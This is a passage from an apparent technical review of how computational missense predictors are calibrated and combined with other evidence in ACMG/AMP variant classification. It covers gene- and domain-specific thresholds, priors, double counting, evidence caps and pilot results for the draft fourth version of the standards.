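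The panel already used a single BayesDel cut-off of 0.16. It added two possible cut-offs, the average scores of its benign variants (−0.008) and its pathogenic variants (0.444), and measured the likelihood ratio for each resulting range. It also tested the ranges with Align-GVGD, an older program that sorts missense variants into classes from C0 to C65, the class most likely to be damaging. The final rules use only the cut-offs of −0.008 and 0.16, and the Align-GVGD class determines how many points a high BayesDel score gets.

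| BayesDel score | Points under the general thresholds | Points under the TP53 rules |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.14 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.55 | +4 | +2 for class C65, +1 for C25 to C55, otherwise 0 |

The benign points do not apply to variants in class C65 or to those that SpliceAI predicts will disrupt splicing. The new rules reduced the number of possible TP53 missense variants without computational evidence from 458 to 348.

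A score of 0.14 now counts in the opposite direction, and a very high score gets at most half its former points. The panel had good reason to reject the general thresholds, but its replacements are less well supported. An average score is a convenient boundary, but the strength of the evidence may not change there. Fortuno and colleagues used the same reference variants to choose the ranges and to measure their strength, which tends to make new ranges look better than they are.

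### Fewer known answers, noisier thresholds

Most genes have far fewer known variants than TP53. For example, *Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations* reports that the panels for RASopathies checked general REVEL thresholds on 40 pathogenic and 32 benign variants. Those 72 variants came from nine genes, three of which contributed only three or four each.

With so few variants, chance can greatly distort the measured ratio. Suppose a gene has ten known pathogenic variants and ten known benign ones, and a high score truly occurs in 50% of pathogenic variants and 10% of benign ones. The true ratio is 5, which is moderate evidence on the 2018 scale. Even if exactly five of the ten pathogenic variants score high, there is a 35% chance that no benign variant does, which makes the measured ratio infinite. There is also a 26% chance that two or more benign variants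 score high, which lowers the ratio to 2.5 or less. If the gene had 100 known benign variants instead, and half the pathogenic variants still scored high, the measured ratio would nearly always be between 3 and 10.

A narrower group of variants therefore fits the gene better but gives a less reliable measurement. One way to get more out of few variants is to assume that the ratio changes smoothly with the score. Badonyi and Marsh (2025), in *acmgscaler*, fit one smooth curve to the pathogenic scores and another to the benign ones, divide the first by the second, and require that the ratio never fall as scores become more damaging. The method needs only ten variants of each kind. In 187 better-studied genes, they repeatedly set thresholds using ten of each and tested them on the rest. Thresholds for grades up to strong mostly held, but those for very strong evidence were unstable.

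Badonyi and Marsh base their grades on a confidence interval for the median result across resamples. This interval is narrower than the range of the results themselves, so it protects less against an unlucky set of ten than Pejaver and colleagues' cautious bound. Badonyi and Marsh also compared their AlphaMissense thresholds with the genome-wide ones in seven genes. Wherever both methods produced a benign threshold, the gene-specific one was easier to meet. But they used a prior of 10%, while the genome-wide thresholds assume 4.41% and require stronger likelihood ratios, so part of this difference may come from the prior rather than the genes.

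In their 2026 study of gene-specific thresholds, Chen and colleagues chose a fitting method for each gene from 11 candidates, including the sliding window used in the genome-wide algorithm. Simple S-shaped curves with two or three adjustable parameters worked best when a gene had few known variants, while more flexible methods, such as a small neural network, did better with more data.

No one knows the true probability for a real variant, so they compared the methods on simulated ones:

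1. Fit curves to the gene's pathogenic and benign scores, and treat these curves as the truth.
2. Draw 30 artificial sets of scores from the curves, each with as many pathogenic and benign variants as the real gene has.
3. Apply every method to each set and compare the points it assigns with the true points.
4. Discard methods that too often overstate the evidence by two or three points.
5. Keep the three methods with the lowest mean error, and choose the one that overstates the evidence least often.

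Chen and colleagues defined a successful calibration as one with a mean error of at most one evidence point. On the 2018 scale, one point is a factor of 2.08, so evidence with a true ratio of 9 might appear as anywhere from about 4.3 to 18.7. Near a class boundary, an error of this size can move a variant from five points to six, and from uncertain to likely pathogenic. Because the limit applies to the mean, some scores can be further off, which makes the separate check for overstatement important. The simulation starts from curves fitted to the gene's known variants, so if those variants are unrepresentative, the simulated truth will be wrong in the same way.

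The group used these simulations to set minimum requirements. A gene with 50 to 99 known variants qualified only if 40% to 70% of them were pathogenic, while genes with more variants could be less balanced. Of the 157 genes that qualified, 132 got their own thresholds for at least one of REVEL, AlphaMissense and MutPred2. These are only about 3% of disease genes, but they include many of the most frequently tested ones. The typical gene among them has 565 uncertain missense variants in ClinVar, compared with 28 for other genes.

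### How much individual thresholds helped

The clearest gain was for REVEL in MSH2. With the gene's own thresholds, 93% of the known variants got evidence in the right direction, compared with 53% under the genome-wide thresholds. The same variants helped to set the new thresholds, which biases the comparison in their favor, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 40 percentage points. Tejura and colleagues had already found that the genome-wide thresholds were misplaced for this gene.

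Chen and colleagues also compared the two approaches in every calibrated gene. For each of the eight grades, they measured the likelihood ratio within each approach's score range and checked which came closer to the ratio the grade requires, preferring cautious ranges. They judged the approach that did better on more grades to be the better one for that gene.

| Predictor | Gene's own thresholds won | Tied | Genome-wide thresholds won | P value |
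|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 65 | 10 | 26 | 0.00003 |
| MutPred2 | 51 | 20 | 34 | 0.041 |
| AlphaMissense | 47 | 17 | 34 | 0.091 |

The AlphaMissense result was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the MutPred2 result barely was. Even for REVEL, the genome-wide thresholds did better in about a quarter of the genes. In a similar comparison, the group's method did better than acmgscaler for all three predictors, including in 55 of 101 genes for REVEL.

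A stricter test used variants that expert panels could classify without computational evidence. In 12 of 16 genes, REVEL evidence based on gene-specific thresholds agreed with those classifications at least as often as evidence based on genome-wide thresholds. It also covered more variants (483 versus 381). The panels themselves had applied computational predictions to only 365 variants, but the gene-specific evidence matched or beat the panels' use of predictions in only six of the 16 genes.

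The group then used genetic and health data from All of Us, a US research programme, to test whether people who carry variants with more points have the disease more often. For BRCA2, the link between points and disease was clearest with AlphaMissense and MutPred2. With REVEL, it was not significant under either set of thresholds. For BRCA1, MSH2, TP53 and TSC2, the gene's own thresholds had no consistent advantage. Few people carry variants in each range, so this test could easily miss a real improvement.

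### A prior for each gene

The gene-specific thresholds also use a separate prior for each gene, which Chen and colleagues estimated with an adapted version of DistCurve. Across 648 genes, the estimates ranged from nearly 0% to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. In 115 genes, the prior was above the 10% used in the 2018 scale. For LDLR and ATM, the estimates agreed well with figures from a British population study and from clinical records. For many other genes, the three sources differed widely, and no one has a reliable way to decide between them.

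A lower prior raises the ratio that each grade requires, so giving genes separate priors causes a problem when a laboratory adds points for a prediction to points for other evidence. Suppose a gene has a prior of 1%, so that strong evidence on the gene's own scale requires a ratio of about 93. If a laboratory adds a moderate item that still has its usual ratio of 4.33, the total is six points and the variant counts as likely pathogenic. But the probability that the variant is pathogenic is only about 80%, not 90%. If the prediction met only the genome-wide requirement of 33.53, the probability would be 59%, so using the gene's own threshold reduces the error without removing it.

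*The prevalence of protein misfolding as a mechanism for hereditary deafness* shows how the prior for a group of genes can be wrong. The study grouped deafness genes by how well they tolerate missense variants and set the priors at 25.7% for the intolerant genes, 10.7% for the average ones and 8.7% for the tolerant ones. Grouping genes this way is reasonable, but each prior is the share of labelled variants that are pathogenic, so it depends on which variants laboratories have chosen to classify.

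The study then kept the probability thresholds that Pejaver and colleagues had derived for a prior of 4.41%, where evidence counts as supporting if it brings a variant's probability of being pathogenic to 10%. In the intolerant genes, the prior is 25.7%. A score that lowers the probability to 10% would therefore count as supporting evidence that the variant is pathogenic, although such a score is about three times as common among benign variants as among pathogenic ones. Reaching the 60% required for strong evidence would take a likelihood ratio of only 4.3, which is moderate on the 2018 scale.

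### Pooling similar parts of proteins

For genes with too few known variants, Chen and colleagues pooled protein domains, which are sections of a protein that recur in similar form in many other proteins. A predictor can score every possible variant in a domain, so they grouped domains whose scores had similar distributions. This grouping doesn't require any classified variants, but it assumes that domains with similar scores overall also have similar scores for their pathogenic and benign variants.

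For REVEL, the researchers sorted 11,565 domains into 98 groups, aiming for a median of about 500 known variants per group. Each group got its own prior, fitting method and thresholds. This extended the calibration to another 2,637 genes.

Two parts of the same protein can now have different thresholds. In the protein made from COL12A1, the collagen domains belong to a group with high scores and the fibronectin domains to one with low scores. The collagen group's own thresholds reduced the number of possible variants without evidence from 7,707 to 1,445, but the fibronectin group had more variants without evidence than before.

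The overall results were mixed. For REVEL, the share of known benign variants with benign evidence rose by 8.5 percentage points, but the share of known pathogenic variants with pathogenic evidence fell by 11.4 points. Some of the lost evidence may have been too strong to begin with, but 3.2 points of the drop came from pathogenic variants that now had benign evidence, which is an error. The domain thresholds were more accurate than the genome-wide ones in only seven of 14 genes when tested on variants that panels could classify without predictions.

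About half of all possible missense variants in these genes lie outside any known domain. Chen and colleagues put them in one group, so those variants still get thresholds based on a broad average.

Among genes with enough known variants for both approaches, a gene's own thresholds did better than the domain thresholds in 86 of 97 genes for REVEL, 75 of 97 for AlphaMissense and 89 of 102 for MutPred2. The group therefore recommends using a gene's own thresholds where they exist and domain thresholds elsewhere. Compared with genome-wide calibration, this combination raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.78 for AlphaMissense and from 0.73 to 0.75 for REVEL. For MutPred2, it lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.71 and provided evidence for about as many variants as before, so a laboratory that relies on MutPred2 has little reason to adopt the domain thresholds.

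## Counting the same information twice

Calibration measures how strong a score is as evidence on its own, whether the thresholds come from the whole genome or from a single gene. A laboratory then adds the score's points to those from other evidence, and the total is right only if the other evidence adds new information. A predictor may give a variant a high score because the variant lies in a critical part of the protein. If the laboratory also awards points for the variant's location, it counts the location twice.

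### When likelihood ratios multiply

Multiplying two likelihood ratios, or adding their points, requires the findings to be conditionally independent, meaning that among pathogenic variants one finding does not change the probability of the other, and the same is true among benign variants. The findings can still be correlated across all variants, since any two useful predictors tend to give pathogenic variants high scores and benign ones low scores. Correlation within either class violates the requirement. For example, two predictors may wrongly flag the same benign variants as pathogenic, just as language models trained on similar text may share errors.

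Suppose two predictors each flag 60 of 100 pathogenic variants and 20 of 100 benign ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. When both flag a variant, multiplying gives a ratio of 9. The true ratio depends on how much the flags overlap:

| Overlap | Pathogenic variants with both flags | Benign variants with both flags | True ratio | Probability from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 36 | 4 | 9 | 50% |
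| Mostly the same variants | 54 | 16 | 3.4 | 27% |
| Few shared false alarms | 50 | 2 | 25 | 74% |

One formula gives the right answer in every row:

ratio of A and B together = ratio of A × ratio of B given A

The ratio of B given A is calculated using only variants that have finding A. When the predictors flag mostly the same variants, the second predictor flags 54 of the 60 pathogenic variants the first flagged (90%) and 16 of the 20 benign ones (80%). Its ratio given the first flag is 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1, so it adds almost nothing to the first predictor's ratio of 3.

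As the last row shows, dependent findings can also be stronger together than the product of their separate strengths. But genetic predictors share so much of their data that multiplying their strengths is more likely to overstate the evidence than to understate it.

The formula is hard to use because few genes have enough known variants to measure the second ratio within the group that already has the first finding. ClinGen has therefore mostly relied on rules about which evidence laboratories may combine.

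### Several predictors for one variant

Laboratories often ran SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD together. In the gnomAD set, Pejaver and colleagues found score correlations of 0.47 between SIFT and PolyPhen-2, 0.49 between SIFT and CADD, and 0.67 between PolyPhen-2 and CADD.

The correlation here comes close to proving that the predictors are dependent within each class, even though it was measured across a mix of pathogenic and benign variants. Suppose two predictors were independent within each class, and each scored pathogenic variants two standard deviations higher on average than benign ones. If only 4.41% of the variants were pathogenic, the correlation would be about 0.14. Most of the measured correlation must therefore come from agreement on variants of the same class, chiefly benign ones. Livesey and Marsh found that newer predictors agree even more closely.

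To avoid double counting, Pejaver and colleagues recommend using one predictor and ignoring the rest. They also advise against adding a program that predicts a single consequence of an amino acid swap, such as a less stable protein, because a general missense predictor may already cover that consequence. They did not test whether missense predictions can be combined with predictions of whether a variant disrupts splicing, which is a different way for it to do harm.

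Using only one predictor discards whatever the others could have added, but researchers can keep that information by measuring the evidence jointly. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* tested AlphaMissense together with predicted changes in protein stability, and found that the stability predictions separated stronger AlphaMissense evidence from weaker. Computational evidence also worked better for amino acids buried inside the protein than for those on its surface. *Combining multiplexed functional data to improve variant classification* solves the same problem for laboratory assays by merging several into one score per variant and grading that score once, so they count as a single item of evidence.

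### Why the choice comes first

A laboratory can follow the one-predictor rule and still inflate its evidence by running several predictors and reporting the strongest result. Laboratories can now choose among seven predictors that ClinGen recommends, including the three that Bergquist and colleagues added.

Suppose the seven are conditionally independent, and each gives moderate evidence of pathogenicity to 30% of pathogenic variants and 5% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. The chance that at least one gives a benign variant moderate evidence is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. For a pathogenic variant, it is 1 − 0.70⁷, or 92%. If a laboratory always reports the highest result, the true likelihood ratio is therefore 92 divided by 30, or about 3. The laboratory records moderate evidence when its procedure provides only supporting evidence. Starting from a 10% prior, it would estimate a 40% probability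 that the variant is pathogenic, when the correct figure is 25%.

Real predictors overlap, which makes this error smaller. If seven predictors always agreed, a laboratory would have nothing to choose between. But if a laboratory adds the scores, overlap makes the error larger.

Pejaver and colleagues ask laboratories to choose a predictor before seeing its scores, and preferably before seeing any other evidence, because someone who already suspects a variant is harmful could otherwise search for one that supports that view. If the chosen predictor can provide no more than moderate evidence, the laboratory can't use a strong result from another. An expert panel may still prefer a different predictor for its gene, as one did for RYR1, a gene linked to dangerous reactions to anaesthetics. This does no harm because the panel's choice applies to every variant in the gene and so isn't made to suit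 a particular one.

Some researchers still choose which predictor to use after seeing the results. *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Predictor Concordance* describes a rule that keeps the stronger level of evidence when REVEL and AlphaMissense agree on the direction. This probably does little harm here, because the study limited AlphaMissense to supporting evidence, so the stronger level was usually REVEL's. Still, the thresholds come from tests of each predictor alone, and nobody measured how strong the combined rule's evidence is.

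### Population frequency

Laboratories also count a variant's frequency as evidence, and some predictors take the same frequency as an input. A variant's rarity may then be counted twice, once when it raises the predictor's score and again when the laboratory adds points for it.

This overlap is fairly easy to remove, because a developer can build a predictor without frequency data. REVEL does not use frequency data directly, and Pejaver and colleagues calibrated a version of BayesDel that leaves it out. They allow laboratories to combine such predictors with frequency evidence without any limit.

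"Direct use" is somewhat ambiguous, because AlphaMissense's scores may reflect a variant's frequency through its gnomAD training data even though the laboratory never enters that frequency. Any double counting should matter less under the draft fourth version of the standards, which gives no points for a variant's absence from databases.

### Hot spots and the cap of four points

Location evidence (PM1), usually worth two points, is harder to separate from a prediction. Hot spots and critical protein regions tend to stay the same across species, and this conservation is one of the main things predictors measure. MutPred2 and VEST4 also use information about a position's structural and functional importance, which a developer could not remove by switching off a single input.

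Pejaver and colleagues therefore capped the combined weight of location and computational evidence (PP3) at strong, or four points. The table shows the cap's effect on a variant with two points for location and a 10% prior.

| Points for the prediction | Plain sum | Probability | Capped sum | Probability | Ratio the cap implies for location, given the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 3 | 50% | 4.33 |
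| 2 | 4 | 67.5% | 4 | 67.5% | 4.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 81% | 4 | 67.5% | 2.08 |
| 4 | 6 | 90% | 4 | 67.5% | 1 |

The cap matters most for a variant with a strong prediction in a hot spot. Without the cap, the variant would get six points and be classified as likely pathogenic, at a probability of 90%, with no evidence from any patient, relative or experiment. The cap limits it to four points, so it stays uncertain at about 68%. The heart patient's variant gets two points for its REVEL score of 0.80 and could get two more for its location, a total of four, so the cap would not affect it.

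The last column restates the cap in terms of the formula for dependent evidence. The cap counts the location as entirely new information when the score is moderate or weaker, and as adding nothing when the score is strong. The real overlap is unlikely to change so abruptly, and Pejaver and colleagues did not measure it. They call for later studies to determine when the two kinds of evidence can be combined and what the maximum should be.

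The cap can therefore allow too few points or too many. Suppose a hot spot has a ratio of 2.08 among variants with a strong score. A variant with both findings then deserves five points and a probability of 81%, but the cap removes one of those points. Now suppose a hot spot has a ratio of only 1.5 among variants with a moderate score. The two findings together then have a ratio of 6.5 and give a probability of 42%, but the cap allows all four points and a probability of 67.5%. The cap prevents the most extreme totals but doesn't correct double counting below the limit.

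It is still a sensible precaution. Before 2022, a prediction could add at most one point, which limited the damage from double counting. Calibration raised the maximum to four, so a prediction and a hot spot could together be enough to classify a variant. Wrongly leaving such a variant as uncertain usually does less harm than wrongly classifying it.

### Known variants at the same position

A related kind of evidence, code PM5, applies when a different amino acid change at the same position is already known to be pathogenic. If one change there damages the protein, another probably will too. A predictor's score may already reflect this if the predictor has identified the position as important. Pejaver and colleagues note the overlap but set no cap on the combined evidence.

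Loong, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) provide some of the missing measurements in *Quantifying prediction of pathogenicity for within-codon concordance (PM5)*. They took 7,541 missense variants in the cancer genes BRCA1 and MSH2 that large laboratory assays had classified as damaging or tolerated, and checked whether ClinVar listed another damaging variant at the same position. The presence of another damaging variant had a likelihood ratio of 8.4, or 2.9 points, compared with two points in the 2015 guidelines.

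They then also required a predictor to rate the new variant at least as damaging as a known one at that position. With REVEL, the combined ratio was 19.6. Dividing 19.6 by 8.4 gives REVEL's ratio given the known neighbour, about 2.3, so the comparison adds slightly more than one point. The ratio is about 2.3 because, among variants with a damaging neighbour, 122 of 245 damaging ones met the REVEL condition, compared with 52 of 244 tolerated ones.

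BLOSUM62, a simple table that scores how similar two amino acids are, did slightly better, with a combined ratio of 27.6. It contains no information about the position, so it can't duplicate the evidence from the neighbour. That might explain its advantage over REVEL, but the confidence intervals overlap. Meta-SNP, which combines several programs as REVEL does, had the highest combined ratio, 41.5, so shared information can't fully explain the differences between tools. REVEL's added value also varied by gene, with a ratio of about 3.3 in BRCA1 and 1.8 in MSH2.

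These figures suggest that a known neighbour should count for more than two points in some genes. *Evaluating the use of paralogous protein domains to increase data availability* also concluded that a known neighbour could count as strong evidence. If the guidelines give a neighbour too few points, that error may partly offset any double counting with the predictor. However, a laboratory can't use these figures to work out how many points a calibrated REVEL score should keep when there is a known neighbour, because Loong and colleagues compared two variants' scores and did not use calibrated thresholds.

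Overlap also depends on how a laboratory defines each kind of evidence. The TP53 expert panel of Fortuno and colleagues previously did not allow location evidence to be combined with evidence from a known neighbouring variant. It now does, because its location evidence depends mostly on how often the specific amino acid change appears in tumours, which is separate from the ClinVar classifications of neighbouring changes. VarSome, a commercial interpretation program, can apply location evidence when a protein domain has at least ten known variants and two-thirds of them are pathogenic. Under that definition, the same known variant could count both as part of the domain and as a neighbour.

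### From pairs to a hierarchy

Evidence other than computer predictions can also be counted twice. *ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity* warns that evidence from a family's pattern of disease is related to evidence from how specific the patient's symptoms are. The TP53 panel does not let a patient with a new, uninherited variant count again as one of the affected people who carry it. It also sets a combined limit of four points for two codes that rely on other variants, one for a known neighbouring variant and one for a different DNA change with the same effect on the protein. Garrett and colleagues drew up their list of pairs to avoid double counting too.

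Rules for pairs of criteria become unwieldy because 28 criteria form 378 pairs, and they can miss overlap among three or more findings. The draft fourth version of the standards groups related evidence instead. ClinGen's draft data format has three main branches: observations of people, locus specificity (how strongly the disease points to this particular gene), and functional and predictive data. Each branch can divide further.

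The program works up from the bottom of this hierarchy. At each level, it adds the scores from the level below and caps the sum at the current level's maximum. In ClinGen's example, observations of affected people contribute 2.5 points and new, uninherited cases contribute 3.0. The sum is 5.5, which the program caps at 5.0 before passing it up a level.

The effect of the caps depends on where they are set. The format caps the total from all human observations at 25 points, far above the ten that make a variant pathogenic, so that cap will seldom change a classification. Predictions and laboratory assays share a branch, where a lower cap could limit their combined weight. But evidence on different branches still adds in full, which assumes that the branches are independent.

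ClinGen labels the format a draft that may change significantly. In its worked example, the three main branches have scores of 9, 4 and 7, which add up to 20, but the stated total is 16, and none of the rules described accounts for the difference.

The standards were still in pilot testing in July 2026. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026), a log of changes to the test software, records the first launch on 10 April 2025 and the start of the third phase on 14 July 2026. On 21 July, ClinGen fixed an error in which the summary of predictive and functional data added up scores before applying the cap. Two days later it introduced an additional cap on splicing evidence. The third phase also dropped a rule for rounding to zero, so fractions of a point may be preserved better than the draft data format suggests.

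### Measuring the evidence together

A cap is a substitute for measuring how strong two findings are together. Pew, Wiffler and colleagues tried to measure this for BRCA1 in *When Two plus Four Does Not Equal Six* (2024). Their laboratory had already found that predictions, key positions, assay results and a little patient data could classify most missense variants in the RING domain, a short section at the start of the protein. The 2024 study tested whether adding the points for such evidence was justified.

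Pew and colleagues did not use ClinVar's labels, which predictions may have influenced. They compared 126,455 people with breast or ovarian cancer with 169,933 controls, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Group variants by their evidence, such as all those that fail a laboratory assay and that a predictor also calls damaging.
2. Calculate the group's odds ratio, which compares how often patients and controls carry its variants.
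3. Estimate the share of pathogenic variants in the group. An odds ratio near 1 means almost none. A ratio near 21.6, the figure for variants that cut the protein short, means almost all, and anything between is a mixture.
4. Treat this share as a probability and convert it to points, starting from a prior of about 10%.

It seemed that location evidence and assay evidence could be added together. The group identified 14 positions in BRCA1 that have barely changed since the distant ancestors of animals, plants and fungi. Variants at these positions that also failed an assay in the RING and BRCT domains had an odds ratio of 26.2, and an estimated 100% were pathogenic. Four points for the assay and two for the position would predict 90%. However, the odds ratio could plausibly be as low as 14.3. In another group of variants in the study, a similar ratio of 14.9 meant that only 79% were pathogenic,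 so the data support the six points without confirming them. A separate assay of the RING domain alone gave a similar odds ratio of 24.8 at the key positions.

Combining predictions with assay results worked less well. For variants that failed the assay and lay outside the key positions, a damaging prediction should have raised the evidence from four points to five. A damaging prediction from REVEL or BayesDel did not change the estimated share of pathogenic variants. Four other predictors raised the share, but Pew and colleagues judged that none reached five points.

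REVEL may still be informative about BRCA1. But a predictor that flags nearly every variant that fails the assay can't distinguish among those variants, however well it performs alone. Pew and colleagues point out that a predictor helps here only when it can correctly disagree with the assay.

The results for Align-GVGD, the older program that the TP53 panel also uses, suggest a milder problem than the study's title implies:

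| Variants that failed the assay, away from key positions | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share pathogenic | Points reported | Points without rounding | Points expected from adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.0 (7.9–18.1) | 71% | 4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Align-GVGD predicts damage | 14.9 (8.0–28.0) | 79% | 4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Align-GVGD is undecided | 10.9 (5.7–20.6) | 68% | 3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Align-GVGD predicts no effect | 6.8 (2.2–20.6) | 49% | 2 | 2.9 | 3 |

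Pew and colleagues round down to whole points. Converting the same percentages without rounding gives totals within 0.2 points of simple addition. This close match doesn't prove that the evidence is independent either, because the three Align-GVGD groups contain only 15 to 23 different variants each and their intervals overlap widely. The finding that predictions fail to add is more convincing for REVEL and BayesDel, where a damaging prediction produced no increase, so rounding can't explain the result.

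The pattern was different for variants with normal assay results. When Align-GVGD also predicted no effect, the combined evidence came to −5 points, the same as adding the two scores. When Align-GVGD predicted damage, adding the scores gives −3 points, but the estimate was +1, which moved the variants from likely benign to uncertain. A prediction that contradicts an assay may therefore deserve more weight than one that agrees with it. The +1 estimate is uncertain, because the odds ratio of 2.53 had an interval from 1.00 to 6.38. Pew and colleagues also used a lower odds ratio, 4.4, to represent a fully pathogenic group for these variants, which raises the estimated share that are pathogenic.

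The study's results also suggest that one cap may not suit every predictor. Single DNA changes can produce 82 missense variants at the 14 key positions. BayesDel gives strong evidence for 56 of them, but for only 17 variants elsewhere in the two domains. A strong BayesDel score in these domains mostly means that the variant is at a key position, so adding points for location would count nearly the same fact twice. MutPred2 gives strong evidence for none of the 82, although 78 of them failed the assay. Location could add much more to a MutPred2 score, but the cap is four points for both predictors.

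Few genes have enough patient data to repeat this analysis, though Pew and colleagues suggest pooling several genes. Researchers are already using combined evidence to reclassify variants. In *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, O'Neill, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied SCN5A, a gene linked to a heart rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. They combined a new assay with hot spots, predictions, population frequency and counts of affected people, and reclassified 104 of 225 uncertain variants as likely pathogenic. A severe loss of function in the assay earns four points, so two more for a hot spot are enough to make a variant likely pathogenic. The BRCA1 results give some support for adding these points together, but they come from a different gene and assay, and from positions that Pew and colleagues selected for exceptional conservation.

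## What calibrated predictions did to classifications

In 2022, Pejaver and colleagues raised the maximum a computer prediction could add to a variant's classification from one point to four. Laboratories that adopted the new weights soon reported what seemed to be too many variants with strong evidence of pathogenicity, and some feared that many were false positives. In *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*, Stenton and colleagues tested whether this fear was justified.

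### Counting strong scores in 300 people

They used the four predictors that Pejaver and colleagues recommended to score the rare missense variants (those with a frequency of at most 1% in gnomAD) of 300 people with suspected genetic disease. The typical person had 75.5 such variants in 3,424 disease genes and 321 across all protein-coding genes.

| Evidence of pathogenicity | Typical number per person, disease genes | Typical number per person, all genes |
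|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Moderate | 3 to 5 | 8 to 16 |
| Supporting | 3 to 5 | 10 to 17 |

None of the four predictors gave strong evidence of pathogenicity for more than four of anyone's variants in the disease genes. Depending on the predictor, 41 to 49 of a person's 75 variants in these genes had benign evidence, and about 18 more had no evidence either way. CADD's old cut-off flagged 65% of gnomAD variants as damaging, which would be about 49 of the 75. Even a variant with a strong score remains uncertain until other evidence adds two points.

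Some of the alarm may have come from running the predictors on every gene, which produced about 2.6 times as many strong scores as running them on disease genes alone. Stenton and colleagues put the prior across the whole genome at about 1%. With that prior, a likelihood ratio of 33.53, the minimum for strong evidence, gives a probability of only 25%. They advise laboratories to use the thresholds only in genes where missense variants cause disease.

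Even a correct prediction may not explain a person's illness. In a recessive disease, people fall ill only if both copies of the gene are faulty, so a healthy person can carry one damaging variant. The participants had on average 2.6 to 4.1 variants with moderate or strong evidence in recessive genes and 0.7 to 1.0 in dominant genes, where one faulty copy is enough to cause disease. The recessive figure is higher partly because the list contains nearly twice as many recessive genes. The dominant figure is more worrying, because most of those scores were false alarms unless such variants caused most participants' illnesses. The calibration allows for such false alarms at the moderate grade, where a variant at the threshold has only a 21% probability of being pathogenic.

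ClinVar had entries for 54–72% of the variants with strong scores, depending on the predictor. Laboratories had classified 12–29% of the variants with entries as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 7–10% as benign or likely benign. The rest were uncertain or disputed. Stenton and colleagues found the low benign share reassuring, but it is low partly because the total includes the undecided variants. Among variants with a definite class, somewhere between 55% and 81% were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. This roughly matches the calibration, under which at least 61% of variants with strong scores should be pathogenic, although laboratories may have used predictions to reach some of those classes.

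The study did not combine the scores with other evidence or establish which variant, if any, had caused each person's illness. It therefore couldn't show how many variants would change class or how many of those changes would be wrong. Stenton and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the calibration, concluded that the new weights were unlikely to lead to too many variants being classified as pathogenic. Their conclusion seems right for disease genes, but mainly because strong scores are rare in those genes.

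### How many classes changed

*Identification of novel variants in carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 gene* used the new weights to reclassify 328 ClinVar missense variants in CPS1, a gene whose enzyme helps the body dispose of ammonia. Likely pathogenic variants rose from 15 to 31 and pathogenic variants from zero to two, so the number that a doctor could act on more than doubled. Uncertain variants fell from 312 to 294, which left 90% of the variants uncertain.

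Chen and colleagues did a similar exercise with 787 variants in 23 genes that ClinGen's expert panels had classified. They replaced the panels' computational evidence with REVEL points from each gene's own thresholds, and the number of uncertain variants fell from 135 to 103. Thresholds for groups of similar protein domains covered 4,082 variants in 106 genes and reduced the number of uncertain variants from 1,755 to 1,555.

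No variant in either exercise moved between the pathogenic and benign sides. This is a weak test, because the arithmetic almost guarantees the result. Suppose a panel classified a variant as likely pathogenic with six points, two of them from a prediction. Replacing those two with the strongest benign score, −4, leaves zero points, which makes the variant uncertain. A likely benign variant at −1 could reach at most five points, which is also uncertain. A switch is possible only if the panel had given the prediction more than two points.

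### Agreement among curators

Laboratories will eventually apply these weights under the fourth version of the standards. Biesecker and colleagues presented a pilot of the draft standards in March 2026. Curators from 28 laboratories, hospitals and research institutes classified 30 variants, and each variant received about 26 classifications. The organisers supplied the clinical data and other supporting evidence so that differences in what curators could find would not affect the results, and everyone used the same online calculator.

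Agreement among the curators exceeded 90% for 28 of the 30 variants on a scale of three classes (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, and benign or likely benign). Agreement fell below 80% for four variants on a finer scale, which keeps all five classes and splits the uncertain one into high, middle and low. Three of those four were large deletions that leave the rest of the protein's sequence in frame, and Biesecker and colleagues concluded that the draft needs clearer guidance on such deletions.

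This kind of agreement shows that people can follow the instructions. If a rule gives a piece of evidence too much weight, 26 careful curators with the same evidence will all reach the same wrong class. Reviewers who score an AI judge's verdicts from one rulebook could agree just as well even if the rulebook gives those verdicts too much weight.

The curators in the pilot also reported whether they agreed with the class that the rules had produced. For one deletion, only 61.5% of them reached the expected class, but just 11.5% objected to the class they had reached. The problem was different for a missense variant with one benign point from predictive data. All 26 curators reached "likely benign", but 11 of them (42.3%) disagreed with it.

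| Evidence for the missense variant | Expected points | Curators who reached "likely benign" | Disagreed with their result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive data only | −1 | 26 of 26 | 42.3% |
| Population frequency only | −1 | 24 of 26 | 42.3% |
| Population frequency only | −1 | 25 of 26 | 23.1% |
| Another cause for the disease | −1 | 25 of 27 | 7.4% |
| Population frequency only | −3 | 27 of 28 | 3.6% |

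Curators had raised this objection before. In an earlier stage with 20 variants, Biesecker and colleagues reported that 8 of 19 curators thought population frequency alone was too little evidence for one likely benign classification. But few objected when a classification rested on one point from another explanation for the disease, perhaps because that is a fact about a patient, whereas a prediction or a frequency can slightly favor a benign classification for thousands of variants.

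### What one benign point adds

The disputed class follows correctly from the draft's assumptions. One benign point lowers the probability that a variant is pathogenic from 10% to about 5%. The laboratory can then say that the variant is about 95% likely to be harmless, but the prior alone already made it 90% likely.

The classification is therefore no more reliable than the prior. The table compares this variant with another from the pilot, which the curators classified as likely pathogenic with eight points.

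| Prior probability | Probability of being pathogenic after −1 point | Probability of being pathogenic after +8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4.41% | 2.2% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 13.8% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 99.7% |

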